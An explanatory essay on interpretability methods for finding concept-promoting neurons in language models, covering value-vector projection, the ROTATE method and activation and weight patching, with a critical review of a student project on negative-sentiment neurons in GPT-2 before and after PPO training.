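Lee and colleagues kept the top 128 vectors for toxicity in GPT-2 medium. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes curse words along with "garbage" and "trash". Neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The last two lists are closer to general condemnation than to obscenity, so a search for negative sentiment could easily return the same neurons.

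As a check, the researchers subtracted a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the residual stream at the last layer while the model generated text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's own direction lowered it further, to 0.245. Both directions therefore affect toxic output, but neither test measures what neuron 770 itself contributes, because the subtraction happens at every step, whether or not the neuron has activated.

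Several choices in the recipe affect which neurons it returns, and the first is the choice of probe. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on the last layer, averaged over all positions in the text. The last layer uses the same coordinates as the unembedding, but value vectors from much earlier layers may not. Because of the averaging, the probe learns to recognise a toxic text, which is not quite the same as predicting a toxic next word. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained probes in the same way for four models, and each probe was more than 91% accurate. When projected to words, GPT-2 medium's probe gave almost nothing but obscenities, while Llama-3.1-8B's gave a mixture of obscenities and unrelated fragments such as "kommen" and "iyah". High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe's direction promotes the right words.

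Cosine similarity ignores the length of the value vector, which partly determines the neuron's strength. In the toy model, the direction for "bad" minus "good" is (−4, 0). Neuron A's value vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with this direction, and neuron B's has 0.89 because B also pushes down "film". The recipe would rank A first, even though B pushes twice as hard per unit of activation and contributes more in the run. Ranking by dot product would avoid this problem, and multiplying by each neuron's average activation on relevant text would be even better.

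The cut-off is arbitrary, and a ranking yields a top 128 whether or not those neurons promote toxic words. If GPT-2 medium's 98,304 value vectors pointed in random directions in their 1,024-dimensional space, about 130 of them would still have a cosine above 0.094 with any given probe. Lee and colleagues tried other cut-offs and report similar results. Yang and colleagues doubled the number to 256 to allow for larger models. They also tried a definition based on the words themselves, counting a neuron as toxic if GPT-4o judged at least one of its top ten words to be toxic. That left 59 neurons in GPT-2 medium, 14 in Mistral-7B, 7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 in Gemma-2-2B. Even by this lenient standard, most of the 256 neurons in the newer models evidently point towards the probe without promoting recognisably toxic words.

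McCormick's *Patterns and Messages* projected all the neurons of GPT-2 small and found that the nearest words were often extremely common ones, such as "the" and "and", or extremely rare ones, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against these tokens, so they may appear in a neuron's list even when they are unrelated to its topic. The paper filtered them out, but noted that the filter probably also hid some neurons that do promote common words. It also found far fewer legible output vectors than input vectors.

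### When the neuron activates

A list of the words a neuron promotes doesn't show when the neuron activates. Researchers usually find this out by collecting the texts that activate it most, or by projecting its key vector to words. The key and value vectors can resemble different words. In GPT-2 small, McCormick found a neuron whose key vector resembles "baseball" and whose value vector resembles "player", which fits the phrase "baseball player". In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that promotes "these" when "today" or "nowadays" are likely predictions, presumably because "these days" would also fit.

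The activating texts often follow more than one pattern. In the 2020 study, students examined the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 neurons in the Wikipedia model. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 5 responded to texts ending in "press", whether the word referred to pressing a button or meeting the press, and also to texts about news in general. A neuron that promotes negative words might activate on bad reviews, medical reports and sentences containing "not", and its word list would be the same in each case.

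### When the sign reverses

The ranking assumes a positive activation. If the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its value vector, which raises the logits of words at the bottom of the list and lowers those of words at the top. If neuron B's activation had been −0.6 instead of 0.6, the neuron would have moved the logit difference by 2.4 towards "good".

In GPT-2 this is a minor problem, because its nonlinearity, GELU, never goes below about −0.17. But Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative activations were sometimes among the ten largest contributors in a layer. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that blocking only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in one small group of neurons harmed a model's grammar far more than blocking them in random neurons.

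Gated models differ because their activations can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the sign of a gated neuron's key vector reverses its activation, so if the value vector changes sign too, the neuron's output stays the same. The sign of the value vector alone is therefore arbitrary, and two neurons that behave identically can have opposite lists. One of their examples, a neuron in OLMo-7B, promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. Many of its strongest negative activations occur on the word "at", in texts where "at once" would fit.

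A search that keeps only the highest cosine similarities will therefore miss some neurons in a gated model. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and by whether the average activation is positive or negative. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity and whose activation is negative adds toxicity, yet it sits at the bottom of the ranking. Checking both ends of the ranking makes such a neuron easy to find, but determining whether it promotes or suppresses the concept requires running the model on text and recording the activation.

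### Early layers

Like the logit lens, vocabulary projection assumes that every layer uses the coordinates of the final residual stream. The 2020 study called this assumption naive and suggested that the near-zero agreement between lists and next words in the lower layers might come from a different coordinate system. Students later found concepts in every layer of GPT-2, so a complete mismatch is unlikely. But GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input words and to score output words, so an early neuron with a clear list may be adding information about the current word, such as a synonym, for later layers to use, rather than promoting a next word.

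This biases a search that covers all layers. A layer with few matching neurons may contain few that promote the concept, or it may express the concept in directions that the projection can't decode. Counts of matching neurons can be compared across layers only if the projection works about equally well in each.

### Splitting a neuron into several lists

A list can also be hard to read because the neuron promotes several things at once. In April 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues introduced ROTATE, a method intended to separate them. It starts from the neuron's weights and searches for nearby directions, called vocabulary channels, that each strongly affect a small set of words. It doesn't need any text or run the model.

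To recognise a good direction, ROTATE uses kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. If *z* is the list of scores that a direction gives to all the words in the vocabulary, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0, and a few outliers raise it sharply because deviations from the mean are taken to the fourth power. If 50 scores out of 50,000 moved from the bell curve to ten standard deviations above the mean, the kurtosis would be about 7.7. A direction that strongly promotes "bad", "awful" and "terrible" while barely affecting other words should score high, and a mixture of many weak effects should score near 0.

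This measure has some independent support. An earlier project identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote one clear concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared these with random neurons from the same layers and found the typical concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

ROTATE reflects the neuron's weight vector *v* in a mirror plane to get a new vector *v'* of the same length, and adjusts the plane step by step to minimise:

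$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v')\big) + 1 - \cos(v', v)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises moving away from the original vector. Without that penalty, the search could settle on any word-aligned direction in the model, even one unrelated to the neuron. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two. Once the search settles, ROTATE hides the words with the most extreme scores and starts again, so the next search has to find a different channel. The researchers ran 50 rounds per weight vector. Without the hiding step, repeated searches found much the same direction.

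The researchers tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They compared the channels with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions that each ideally stand for one concept. For each neuron, they used the autoencoder directions closest to the neuron's weights.

In the first test, a language model wrote a description of each channel, then 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more. In the second, a language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description out of five. The table gives the share of passes and of correct choices, with the better of two autoencoder variants in each case:

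| Model and layer | Test 1: ROTATE | Test 1: autoencoder | Test 1: random | Test 2: ROTATE | Test 2: autoencoder | Test 2: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better throughout, though in three of the four layers at least 40% of its channels failed the first test, and in Gemma more than half did. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because they were trained to describe the residual stream, not to take neurons apart. More importantly for finding concept-promoting neurons, both tests used the gate vector, so they measure how well the channels explain when a neuron activates, not which words it promotes.

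The evidence for value vectors comes from an ablation test. The researchers inserted a value vector into a prompt that leads the model to put the vector's content into words, then counted how many generated tokens belonged to a given channel. Removing that channel from the vector cut the count by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24% on average, with wide variation between cases. This suggests that the channels are largely separate. But a value vector is far shorter than a word's vector, so the researchers had to multiply it by as much as 400 to make the model respond to it. The test measures what the model can decode from the weights under those conditions, not how the neuron affects the next word in ordinary text.

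For example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma has an output channel that promotes "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, which happens on code with comparison operators and on text about plus and minus signs. Other channels act when the activation is negative, as in "it wasn't until 1817", and promote "wasn't" and "didn't", "until" in several languages, and "wait". A search for words with negative sentiment might pick out this neuron because it promotes "negative", although it concerns arithmetic and grammar, not sentiment.

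Splitting a value vector doesn't change its direct effect, which still depends on the whole vector, and one channel can cancel another's push towards "bad". A check by Avrahamy and colleagues on 20 of Gemma's gate vectors suggests that this could matter. They looked up each channel's top 50 words in the undivided vector's list, and 97% were outside the top 200. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about where a word chosen at random would fall. They conclude that channels reveal words the ordinary list never shows. If value vectors behave the same way, many of those words would also get little direct push from the neuron as a whole.

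ROTATE can be applied to ungated models like GPT-2, but the published tests cover only Llama and Gemma. Processing one layer on a high-end GPU takes about four hours for Gemma and about seven for Llama, so searching a full model is feasible but slow. ROTATE finds only directions that line up with words, so it can't describe neurons that affect the output without promoting any words.

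## How does activation patching measure a causal effect?

Unlike the logit lens and word lists, activation patching changes the model's computation. It copies a value from another run into one chosen point, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
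2. Run the model on the first prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and record the output.
4. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the first. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Compare the outputs of steps 3 and 4, for instance the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
6. Repeat for every component of interest.

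Researchers call the first run "clean" and the second "corrupted", even when the second prompt is a perfectly ordinary sentence. They usually convert the result to a score, where *L* is the logit difference between the two answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score can fall below 0 if a patch pushes the output the wrong way, or rise above 1 if it pushes the output too far. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions match. Their outputs should also differ clearly, because that difference is the denominator of the score.

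Copying an activation back into the run it came from should leave the output unchanged, so this is a simple way to check the code. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B failed a check of this kind, and their patching results correlated only weakly or unstably with other measurements.

### Where the method comes from

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches, which is the intermediate step, may also affect their illness. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models, treating parts of the model as the intermediate steps.

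In the main example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. Two experiments measure how much of this change passes through a given component. One keeps "nurse" but sets the component to the value it has with "man". The other changes the word to "man" but holds the component at its value for "nurse".

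The first experiment is activation patching. Vig and colleagues call its result the indirect effect, because the word influences the output through the component. This indirect effect corresponds to the component's total effect as defined earlier, since the later layers can change in response to the patch. Their "direct effect" is the part of the word's influence that bypasses the component, not a neuron's direct effect on the logits.

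Vig and colleagues used 2,873 prompts about professions and found that a tiny fraction of neurons had as much effect as all of them together. Most of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This was partly inevitable, because they patched at the position of the profession, where replacing the whole embedding amounts to replacing the word. They used "neuron" for a single number in a layer's output vector, so the result doesn't apply directly to the hidden units of MLP layers.

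*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a variant called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. One typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". The corrupted run used the same prompt but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". Over 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. This was early evidence that MLP layers in the middle of a model matter for recalling facts.

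### Patching the toy model

In the toy model, the clean run starts at (0.2, 0.5). Suppose the corrupted run starts at (0.2, 0), so it has no component in the "film" direction that activates neuron A.

| Run | Activation of A | Activation of B | Final stream | Logit of "bad" minus "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.6 | (−0.9, 0.2) | 3.6 | 100% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | (0.2, 0) | −0.8 | 0% |
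| Corrupted, with A patched | 1.0 (copied) | 0.6 | (−0.9, −0.3) | 3.6 | 100% |
| Corrupted, with B patched | 0 | 0.6 (copied) | (−0.4, −0.3) | 1.6 | 55% |

Patching A restores the whole difference of 4.4, because it also activates B. Patching B restores only B's own contribution of 2.4.

As with ablation, A's result includes B's 2.4, so the two scores add up to 155% and aren't shares of the behaviour. For the same reason, A now ranks above B, although B has the larger direct effect. B's score measures only the effects of its activation, whatever caused that activation.

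### Restoring or disrupting

The procedure so far, restoring (or "denoising"), copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to bring back the clean answer. Researchers can also do the reverse, disrupting (or "noising"), which copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to keep that answer. In the toy model, both directions give 100% for A and 55% for B, but in general they can give completely different results.

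Suppose a late neuron promotes "bad" only if two earlier neurons are both active, and the corrupted prompt activates neither. Restoring just one of the two has no effect because the other is still inactive. Disrupting either one breaks the answer, so only disruption identifies them both. If instead either early neuron is enough by itself, restoring either one recovers the answer, but disrupting just one has no effect because the other remains active. Later layers that compensate for a loss can likewise make an important neuron look unimportant.

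Restoring can also miss a component that the output depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron promotes "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not. Restoration would therefore find only the neuron, even though the neuron needs the head to activate, while disruption would find both.

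### Choosing the contrast

A patch transfers only what differs between the two prompts, so patching is more specific than ablation, but the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while comparing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies those that handle the language. Neither comparison can identify a component that only represents that the sentence is about a place.

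*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) remarks that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". That study of multiple-choice questions used two corruptions, one that swaps the correct answer's symbol and another that swaps its content. In a search for negative-sentiment neurons, replacing "dull" with "superb" in a film review would find neurons that respond differently to praise and criticism. This replacement would miss a neuron that responds equally to any strong opinion, even if that neuron helps to produce the word "awful".

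Random noise avoids the need for matched prompts, but it can change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two approaches on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in MLP effects around layer 16, as in the original causal tracing. With matched prompts, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out.

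They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. After the names are swapped, these heads attend strongly to the other name. After noise is added, they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that control them recovered the answer fully after a swap but only about halfway after noise.

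Matched prompts gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks in another model, so noise doesn't always exaggerate. Still, Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts wherever they are available. They also found that the results depend on which words differ. Patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer when they changed only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

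### Choosing the measure

The toy scores change if we use the probability of "bad" instead of the logit difference. That probability is 0.78 in the clean run and 0.21 in the corrupted run. Patching A raises it to 0.89, a score of 119%, because "film" competes less strongly with "bad" in the corrupted run than in the clean one. Patching B raises it to 0.69, a score of 83% instead of 55%.

B gains so much because probability is not proportional to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Components mostly act by adding to logits, so a logit difference is a more natural unit for their effects. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* also uses logits because they vary more smoothly and give a more stable score.

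Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the correct name's logit in sentences like the one about John and Mary. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had a probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, just above the 0.027 drop they required to detect a head. They detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

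The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise without any increase in the logit of "bad". A patch that damages the model may lower the logit of "good", which the corrupted run favours, and so increase "bad" minus "good". A neuron that suppresses "good" can also get the same score as one that promotes "bad". Researchers should therefore check the two logits separately before calling a neuron concept-promoting.

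### Choosing the unit and the path

Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at one position, the output of an attention head or MLP layer, a single neuron, or only the part of the stream that lies along one direction. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units and then moving to smaller ones.

However, the effects of patching small units separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together. When Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, or patching them together may stop corrupted information from getting through between them. Causal tracing originally patched MLP layers in groups, so its peak effect is that of a group of layers rather than any single layer.

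Path patching limits which later components a patch can affect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located. To measure a component's direct effect, a researcher patches it but holds the later components at the values they had without the patch. In the toy model, this means patching A while holding B at 0. The stream then ends at (−0.3, 0) and the logit difference is 1.2, so A scores 45%. B still scores 55% because no component comes after it. The two scores now add up to 100%, and B ranks first again.

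Studies differ in what they hold fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John and Mary, froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLP layers and normalisation. Its "direct" effects therefore include influence that passes through later MLP layers. Measuring a neuron's direct effect without that influence requires freezing those layers too.

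In a related test of factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers had nearly as much effect as it did without holding the MLP outputs fixed. This suggests that the early layers influence the answer mainly through the middle MLP layers.

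### Patching between two versions of a model

The two runs can also use the same text with two versions of a model, so they differ only in the model's training. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used this approach to study how a model memorises wrong labels. It replaced MLP neuron activations in the later version with those from a version that had not yet memorised the labels, then scored the result with the usual formula.

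In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched whole layers between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For 80 pairs of responses, Chaudhury measured how much more probability the model assigned to the response that human raters had preferred. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model raised this margin, mostly in the middle layers. Chaudhury concludes that a narrow band of layers is responsible for the tuned model's preferences.

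That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study covers a single pair of models, and a layer's activations carry the results of all earlier layers. Chaudhury also fitted a regression to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and it was negative, so larger differences at that layer predicted smaller gains. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that layer 8 holds most of the effect.

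### Weight patching

A component can have a high patching score because it produces a behaviour or only because it passes it on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, try to tell these cases apart by copying weights instead of activations. They take a base model and a version trained for some ability, copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, and run it on the same text. If the base model then shows part of the ability, the copied weights must contribute to it.

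Suppose the toy model has been trained, and training changed only neuron A's key vector, which was originally (0, 0). On the text that starts at (0.2, 0.5), the untrained version gives a logit difference of −0.8 and the trained version gives 3.6. Patching B's activation from the trained version into the untrained one scores 55%. Patching B's weights scores 0%, because training didn't change them, while patching A's weights scores 100%. Training therefore introduced the new behaviour in A, and B responds to it.

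Sun and colleagues studied six kinds of instruction, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas, in three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. No single next word shows whether a model is following such an instruction, so they averaged the difference in the residual stream with and without the instruction to get a direction for each task. They then checked that adding this direction to the base model made it follow the instruction more often. They measured the gap between the two models in a pair by similarity to this direction, and scored each component by the share of that gap its weights restore.

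On the capital-letters task, activation patching between the models mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons had large effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that training put the ability in the early neurons, and that the heads collect and route the signal.

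They also traced which neurons supply the 20 top heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, an average of 35% of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list, rising to 54% for the best-matching head. Some of this overlap arises because both rankings multiply the change in a neuron's weights by a gradient, which favours neurons whose weights changed a lot. A more independent test is to copy the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model. Doing so restored a substantial part of the trained model's performance, and the weight-patching selection did better than the activation-patching one.

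Ranking neurons by their value vectors alone matched the full ranking much less closely than ranking them by their key or gate vectors alone, so the training seems to have affected when neurons activate more than what they output. The early neurons' word lists were more abstract than those of the later neurons that carry out the instruction. A search through word lists would therefore tend to find the later neurons and miss the early ones, which appear to be the source.

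Testing every neuron exactly with weight patching took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. A gradient approximation takes seconds, but it found only 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model and 49% in the largest. Weight patching finds the source of a difference between two particular models, so it can't locate the source of negative sentiment in GPT-2 without a second version that differs in that respect.

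### How far a score reaches

Even exact patching scores vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With that much variation, an average over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean. That is precise enough for most purposes, but the score on any one prompt could still be far from the average.

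Faster methods that estimate the scores from gradients were much noisier, with standard deviations often larger than the mean. Méloux and colleagues used such methods to select the important connections, then repeated the selection on resampled data. Across three models and three tasks, an average of 56% of the connections in either of two selections were in both. The researchers recommend resampling the prompts and reporting how much the result changes.

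The evidence on rewording is mixed. In the same study, selections from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 80%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that different sentence templates tend to activate different parts of a model, so a single set of components may not explain a behaviour in all its forms.

A patch, like setting a neuron to zero, can put the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across many kinds of intervention, though often harmless. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether successful patches depend on later neurons leaving their normal range, in four models from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. None of the successful patches that copied the whole residual stream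 at one position did. But when the researchers planted artificial pathways in the models, the test detected 80 to 94% of the cases that relied on abnormal single neurons and at most 2.6% of those that relied on abnormal combinations of normal values. Patches along a direction chosen by an optimiser are riskier, since the search can settle on a misleading direction.

Even when none of these problems arise, a patching score depends on the choice of contrast. Suppose the toy model's corrupted prompt starts at (0.7, 0.5) instead of (0.2, 0). Its logit difference is again −0.8, so the gap to the clean run is still 4.4. But both prompts now contain the "film" direction and give neuron A the same activation, so patching A changes nothing. A's score falls from 100% to 0%, while B's stays at 55%, even though the clean text and the weights are the same as before. A patching score therefore supports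 a claim about an effect on these prompts, with this contrast and this measure.

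## How were the methods combined to find negative-sentiment layers in GPT-2?

Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, located a group of negative-sentiment neurons in layers 6 to 9 of GPT-2. The paper was their final project for a course at Brown University, and its main aim was to find out whether training a model to write positive text removes its ability to write negative text or only keeps it from using that ability. They adapted their methods from Lee and colleagues, who had asked the same question about toxicity.

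Value vector analysis alone located the negative-sentiment layers in GPT-2. The logit lens was used afterwards to compare the model before and after training, and none of the paper's experiments used activation patching.

The model was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on 50,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews from IMDb. Its layer and neuron numbers are consistent with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11 in the project's code. Because of the fine-tuning, the findings may not hold for the GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

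### Six neurons from a ranking of value vectors

The search followed the probe-and-rank recipe that Lee and colleagues used for toxicity. Anand and Getzen trained their probe to tell negative IMDb reviews from positive ones, again using the last layer's residual stream averaged over all tokens. The paper publishes six of the neurons whose value vectors pointed most closely along the probe's negative direction:

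| Layer | Neuron | Top words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2360 | unus, disastrous, deteriorated |
| 7 | 2394 | useless, mediocre, worthless |
| 7 | 2464 | fail, Fail, Wrong |
| 8 | 2635 | bad, horrendous, problematic |
| 9 | 3047 | negligible, diminished, fewer |
| 9 | 484 | insufficientlessness, inability, incorrect |

The fragment "unus" probably begins a word such as "unusable", and "insufficientlessness" looks like two tokens printed without a gap.

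Each list has a clear theme, but the theme isn't always sentiment. "Mediocre" and "horrendous" fit a negative film review, but neuron 3047 promotes words for small amounts, and neurons 2464 and 484 promote words for failure and error. Such words are also common in technical writing, where they often express no opinion. Some of these neurons may therefore promote a broader concept, such as lack or deficiency, that correlates with negative reviews.

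The paper does not report the probe's accuracy or the neurons' cosine similarities, so it is unclear how far these six stand out from vectors that would rank highly by chance. The word lists are therefore the main evidence that the ranking found neurons related to negativity, and they are reasonable evidence because random vectors would rarely produce six lists this coherent.

The project page, *hacking-gpt*, goes further and describes neurons in layers 6 to 9 that "consistently activated" for negative concepts. The table can't support that claim because it came from the weights alone.

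### Why layers 6 to 9?

Anand and Getzen add that the vast majority of negative value vectors were in the second half of the model, but they don't say how many there were in total or in each layer. The second half is layers 6 to 11, numbered from 0, and includes all six published neurons.

This clustering is unlikely to be pure chance. Six neurons scattered at random over 12 layers would all fall within a run of four neighbouring layers only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that nobody picked the six for their layers or readable words, which is uncertain because the paper describes them only as a group of the most negative vectors. Even if the cluster is real, it could have causes unrelated to sentiment.

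One such cause is that neurons promoting any coherent set of words are more common in later layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) projected the value vectors of five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. In all five, neurons that promote a coherent set of words, such as years, became more and more common after about the halfway point. At the end of the network, neurons that suppress such sets became much more common. The pattern was largely the same in five models from another family.

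A search for neurons that promote years or pronouns would therefore probably also find most of them in the second half. The switch to suppression might explain why the table contains no neurons from layers 10 and 11, but GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small, so the depths match only roughly. Showing that layers 6 to 9 are specially connected to negative sentiment would require dividing the number of negative neurons in each layer by the number of neurons there that promote any clear set of words.

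The probe may also favour late layers, though this is an inference that Anand and Getzen did not test. The residual stream's coordinates drift with depth, so a direction learned at the last layer should match the value vectors of nearby layers better than those of distant ones.

Measurements on a newer model fit this inference. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed a separate direction for each of six emotions at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the deeper layers, the directions for the same emotion were closely aligned, with cosine similarities typically above 0.90. A last-layer direction would therefore work well for other late layers but be a riskier substitute in early ones. But if this bias were the whole explanation, layers 10 and 11 should supply the most neurons, and none of the six published neurons are in those layers. With so few neurons and no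 count per layer, one can't tell how much the probe contributed.

Anand and Getzen's ranking could include a neuron that almost never activates. Wang and colleagues also avoided this weakness. They scored each neuron by its activation times the dot product of its value vector with that layer's own emotion direction, averaged over many texts, so a neuron ranked highly only if it added to the emotion in those texts. In their ablation tests, though, they took the same number of neurons from every layer, so those tests don't show which layers matter most.

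Patching studies of sentiment in GPT-2 give a partly different set of layers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) points to layers 8 and 9, and Hatua's *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) points to layers 0 to 3 and 8 to 11.

### The logit lens compared two models

After the search, Anand and Getzen used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the model to write positive reviews. In PPO, the model writes text, a reward model scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the score while limiting the size of each change. The reward model was DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify the sentiment of IMDb reviews. On prompts not used in training, the average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

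According to the project page, a DistilBERT sentiment classifier was also the measure of success. The rise therefore shows that the model learned to write text that this kind of classifier rates as positive, and human readers may judge positivity somewhat differently.

Anand and Getzen then applied the logit lens to both versions of the model and plotted how prominent one swear word was at each layer. After PPO, the word was less prominent throughout the model, not just in the last few layers. They describe this as a common trend for concepts overall, but the published plot covers only that word.

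Lee and colleagues had plotted the same swear word in their work on toxicity. It is a poor stand-in for negative sentiment, because people also swear when they are impressed, and many hostile reviews contain no swearing. It also does not appear in any of the six published word lists. Plotting "mediocre" or "worthless" would have been more relevant to the neurons in the table.

This comparison could not have located the neurons even with a better word. PPO had changed all the layers at once, so a lower reading at layer 7 could come from a change in layer 2.

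The paper's formula and the short code sample on the project page also leave out the final normalisation. If the analysis left it out too, the reading after the last layer would not match the model's real output. A change in the length of the residual stream would also change the word's probability, even if the stream's direction stayed the same.

### Weights that hardly moved

PPO greatly changed the model's behaviour while barely changing its weights. Almost all of the weight vectors that changed had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their old versions. The words in the table were the same before and after training. Anand and Getzen conclude that PPO left the negative concepts in place and that the model learned a "wrapper" that avoids them.

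A cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to a turn of about 1.1 degrees, which can be enough to affect a neuron's activation. Two random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative. Turning a key vector by 1.1 degrees directly towards the residual stream would raise their cosine by about 0.02, more than half of that typical value. Most changes would be less direct, but there are tens of thousands of neurons and their effects can add up, so small changes in the weights are compatible with a large change in behaviour.

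The 0.9998 figure may not cover the neurons in the table. The paper presents it as a result for the full model, but the code sample on the project page compares only layers 10 and 11. If the figure came from that code, the unchanged word lists would be the only published evidence that the value vectors in layers 6 to 9 stayed the same. Three matching words per neuron are a coarse check, though a large change in the vectors would probably have altered at least one list.

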